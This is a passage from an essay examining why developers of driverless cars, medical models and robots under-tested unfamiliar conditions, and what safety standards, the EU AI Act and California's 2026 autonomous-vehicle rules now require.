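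Unfamiliar conditions have also caught developers unprepared when they knew the stakes were high, as with Uber's test car and Epic's sepsis model. In *Everyone Wants to Do the Model Work, Not the Data Work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 practitioners who worked in areas such as health care and credit in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a data problem causes further problems later. Some had trained their models on clean data and then had to cope with dust or rain on the sensors.

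The interviewees were not a random sample, and data cascades include problems unrelated to unfamiliar conditions. Still, if low stakes were the main cause of neglect, we would expect people who build medical systems to have largely avoided it.

### Conditions that are hard to stage

Some unfamiliar conditions are missing from tests because they are too dangerous or too expensive to produce. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research laboratory for robot safety, write that many unsafe scenes cannot be ethically reproduced with real robots. Waiting for rare events is also expensive, since driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with confidence that they match the human record. Learning by trial and error can also be dangerous and expensive. Amodei gave the example of robot helicopters, which can wreck themselves while learning to fly.

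Arnold and Toner describe a common compromise in which a company checks a small sample of a system's decisions by hand. This may show that the system behaves acceptably on average, but it gives no confidence about extreme cases.

The expense of staging explains why a robot has no practice with burning staircases, but it is a much less convincing explanation for many of the failures on public roads. A company can use a dummy, some cones and a bus to test how its car responds to a pedestrian in the middle of the road, a row of cones or a stopped school bus. Cost was hardly the obstacle for Uber, whose designers had not allowed for pedestrians in the middle of the road.

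### Rewards for better scores

Researchers build careers on published results, and the results that attract attention are usually improvements. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the papers emphasised performance. Only 15% explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential to do harm. A researcher who took these papers as models would learn to aim for higher scores. But academic papers are indirect evidence about companies, which also have to consider customers and legal risks.

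In companies, the pressure comes partly from competitors. Arnold and Toner expect firms that fear falling behind to cut corners on testing. Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which does not use machine learning. Boeing rushed its development to compete with Airbus, and two of the planes crashed.

Robot makers also compete for attention with videos. According to Fortune's *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (2025), Deepak Pathak, the head of Skild AI, showed one of the robotics company's robots skipping down a pavement and pointed out that it was interacting only with the ground. He said walking up stairs is harder because a person uses vision to make constant corrections. Another speaker said that viral videos do not show how a robot was trained or whether it can work in an uncontrolled setting. Robot benchmarks that score only task success also leave out much of this information.

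New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, writes that language models' benchmark scores keep rising without a matching improvement in real-world reliability. This is a little too sweeping for AI in general, since robot policies have improved on altered tasks as well as standard ones, and newer language models are less affected by rewording.

The upkeep of testing software gives some idea of what the field rewards after publication. In January 2026, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues examined 28 free tools for testing how models respond to altered inputs (*Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, 2026). Developers had changed the main code of only five in the previous 180 days. Another 22 had gone unchanged for at least that long, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it. The researchers estimated that half of such tools go inactive within about 40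 months and that only 30% stay active for five years. The inactive tools included CleverHans, which more than 6,400 users had marked as a favourite.

A test tool needs upkeep because the machine-learning software around it keeps changing. An outdated tool may stop running or, worse, give false reassurance. But Owotogbe and colleagues point out that an inactive tool may still work well, and that research software tends to decline once the paper is out or the funding ends. Without figures for other research software, the count does not show that robustness tools fare worse. Most of the robustness tools test for deliberate attacks, so even the five active ones may be of little use to someone worried about floods.

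### The hope that more data would be enough

An obvious way to fix the mistake in Google's photo app is to collect more pictures of people with dark skin. Adding data works well when somebody has found a gap. A more ambitious hope is that a large enough collection will also fill the gaps nobody has found, so that developers have little need to look for them.

There is little evidence that developers neglected other work because of this hope. A company that gathers more data may simply want better average performance. The hope was also partly justified. Training in about a hundred homes made robots much better in new homes, but training CLIP on more and more photographs did not make up for a lack of drawings.

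*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives some reasons why developers might reasonably have trained and tested on familiar cases. It argues that a neural network's performance declines gradually as inputs become less familiar, although engineers often call these networks brittle, as if they worked well within some boundary and failed beyond it. If the decline is gradual, slightly broader training data should help with slightly stranger situations, though not with sudden failures such as a collapsing staircase.

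The paper also argues that even in familiar conditions, neural networks fail at rates orders of magnitude above what certifiers usually accept in critical systems. A developer whose system gets 3% of ordinary cases wrong has a good reason to fix those errors first, since ordinary cases are far more common than unfamiliar ones. This may be the most innocent explanation for the neglect, but it becomes weaker as ordinary errors become rare, because unfamiliar cases then make up more of the remaining failures.

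### A shortage of methods

Makers of aircraft autopilots and train brakes use demanding engineering techniques to prove that their systems are safe. Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* claims that developers of medical diagnosis systems, delivery drones and assistive robots do not use them, and its author was willing to bet that the same was true of driverless cars. He thinks this is partly because the field moves quickly, but mainly because learning is incompatible with the traditional way of designing safety-critical systems.

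CSET makes a similar comparison in an introduction to AI safety. Control theory lets engineers build aircraft with a guarantee that the chance of failure is extremely low, but modern machine learning has no comparable guarantee. In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*. It sets out a research agenda for bringing machine learning and safety engineering together, which implies that the field did not yet have the methods to do so.

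This explanation fits Steinhardt's own diagnosis and the theoretical limits on guarantees. It also fits the high-stakes failures, unlike the explanation that familiar cases were cheaper to train and test on. But developers can run useful tests without being able to prove anything. Uber, for example, needed no new mathematics to test how its software responded to someone crossing the road.

The explanations probably reinforced one another. While failures had minor consequences, companies had little reason to pay for better methods, and the usual benchmarks didn't show that they needed any. When companies began building systems for cars and hospitals, they kept using the existing methods.

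### The case against the claim

Researchers have studied the problem for years. They had published a book of work on dataset shift by 2009, and by 2020 there were too many training methods for new conditions for Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz to compare them all. But the shifts they studied were often fairly mild. Koh and colleagues limited the WILDS benchmark to shifts that they thought a system could learn to handle. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a research agenda in which researchers called specifically for tests with large shifts and very rare events, and for ways to stop agents from competently carrying out the wrong routine.

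Driverless-car companies are the best counterexample among developers. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a human driver. This roughly fits the cost calculation, since a crash can cost a car company far more than a bad recommendation costs a website. But most test miles are ordinary driving, so the total does not show how much the companies spend preparing for rare conditions.

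One could also accept that developers put the problem off and argue that they were right to. If each failure costs $1, the $5 million is better spent on something else. Google seems to have regarded the problem as one for the future, even though its own photo app had already shown that it was current. Google Research's *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) described the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' paper, including distributional shift, as "forward thinking, long-term research questions".

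Steinhardt called the objection that it was too early for safety research "quite reasonable in the abstract". He replied that researchers already understood some of the risks, that some would materialise in the medium term, and that the research would often make existing systems more useful. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017) reports Amodei's similar view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present-day problems. If both were right, developers would have gained something from starting early, even while failures did little harm.

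Delaying the work is also risky because systems outlast the conditions people built them for. Arnold and Toner point out that airlines and stock exchanges still use COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and they think machine-learning models from 2020 could easily remain in use for decades. The stakes can also rise faster than research progresses. The crash in Tempe happened less than three years after Steinhardt's essay.

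Some people did work on unfamiliar conditions. The narrower claim is much better supported: developers put systems into cars and hospitals after tests that left out conditions they could have foreseen and, in several cases, could have tested cheaply.

### What standards and laws now require

Engineers have written standards for unforeseen conditions. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm caused by a design that was inadequate for the situation rather than by a broken part. The Tempe crash is an example, since Uber's sensors detected the pedestrian in time. The standard divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. Makers must reduce the risk from known hazards to an acceptable level and look for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

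UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The maker must consider long lists of hazards and keep checking the argument against what happens on the road, but the standard does not prescribe a particular test or number of test miles.

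Neither standard requires perfect safety. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, explains that people may accept a delivery robot as safe enough if its maker can show that accidents are rare and much less frequent than those caused by humans. This is hard to show for unknown hazards. Companies can also generally ignore both standards unless a regulator or customer insists on them.

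Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Makers may meet this requirement with backup or fail-safe plans, so a system does not have to handle every situation if it has a safe fallback. The duties have not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

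California's rules for driverless vehicles are much more concrete. Since 2018, makers have had to tell the state's DMV the operational design domain of each vehicle. On 28 April 2026 the DMV added several requirements, which the California State Assembly summarises:

- A maker must describe how a vehicle reaches a safe state, or at least comes to a controlled stop, when its driving system fails.
- It must report each time a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it, including how long this took and whether several of its vehicles stopped at the same time.
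- From July 2026, its staff must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- An ordinary car must complete 50,000 test miles with a human driver before it can drive without one.

The San Francisco blackout shows why the reports and the telephone line matter. Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The DMV had been learning about stuck cars from the news and social media.

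The mileage requirement is much weaker evidence of safety. Waymo reports that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is an average of 0.19 per 50,000 miles. A car as dangerous as a human driver would therefore have about an 83% chance of completing the test without an injury crash. By the rule of three, completing it without one is compatible with an injury crash rate about 16 times the human rate. As the Assembly describes it, the requirement also doesn't specify driving conditions, so a company could complete it in good weather on quiet roads.

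The DMV's new powers may do more to change companies' incentives. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did. It can now reduce a fleet, restrict the roads, weather or hours in which the cars drive, or require a person on board. Its November 2026 freeway order was one of these partial restrictions. The 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn caused no collisions, so Waymo probably owed nobody damages, but the incidents were still expensive because it lost its freeway rides. The regulator had raised L, the cost of a failure in the calculation, without waiting for someone to get hurt.

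Police officers can also issue notices of noncompliance to a vehicle's maker, but these carry no penalty under the rules, so they will not make the $5 million worth spending.

### General-purpose robots

Robots that do many different jobs have no equivalent of California's rules for cars. Alt and colleagues explain that existing robot standards treat safety as a mechanical matter and aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force. Robots that have to touch things to do their work mostly stay behind fences or similar equipment. Fences protect people and also keep the robot's surroundings much as its makers expected. Household robots work without fences, so they can encounter situations their makers did not expect.

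A household robot can also do harm without hitting anyone, for example by handing a knife to a toddler. Makers of driverless cars can treat most contact as a failure, but a dishwashing robot touches something nearly all the time. An operational design domain is also much harder to write down for a kitchen with a child in it than for a road network. Alt and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act classes most advanced robots as high-risk, but that makers lack good technical ways to meet its robustness and oversight requirements. Their new laboratory will work on these problems, so they have an interest in saying this, but the robot trials support them, at least on robustness.

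Robots could also take longer to repair. In June, Waymo updated its recalled cars within two weeks. Alt and colleagues write that shutting down or changing a fleet of robots may require visits to many homes, warehouses and hospitals, and that keeping the robots permanently connected to a network would create security and privacy risks.

*What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, from the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, describes researchers who consider it settled that foundation models can control robots, but still question whether that control can be made reliably safe. Customers will not necessarily force robot makers to answer that question. Alt and colleagues note that employers have adopted technologies that severely harmed large numbers of workers before regulation caught up.

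Developers train and test largely for the situations buyers ask about. A fire service that buys a robot to search burning buildings will want to see it work in a burning building, so its maker loses sales if the robot fails there. A parcel company has little reason to ask what its stair-climbing robot does in a fire, and if the robot blocks the stairs while people are trying to leave, those people will suffer most of the loss.
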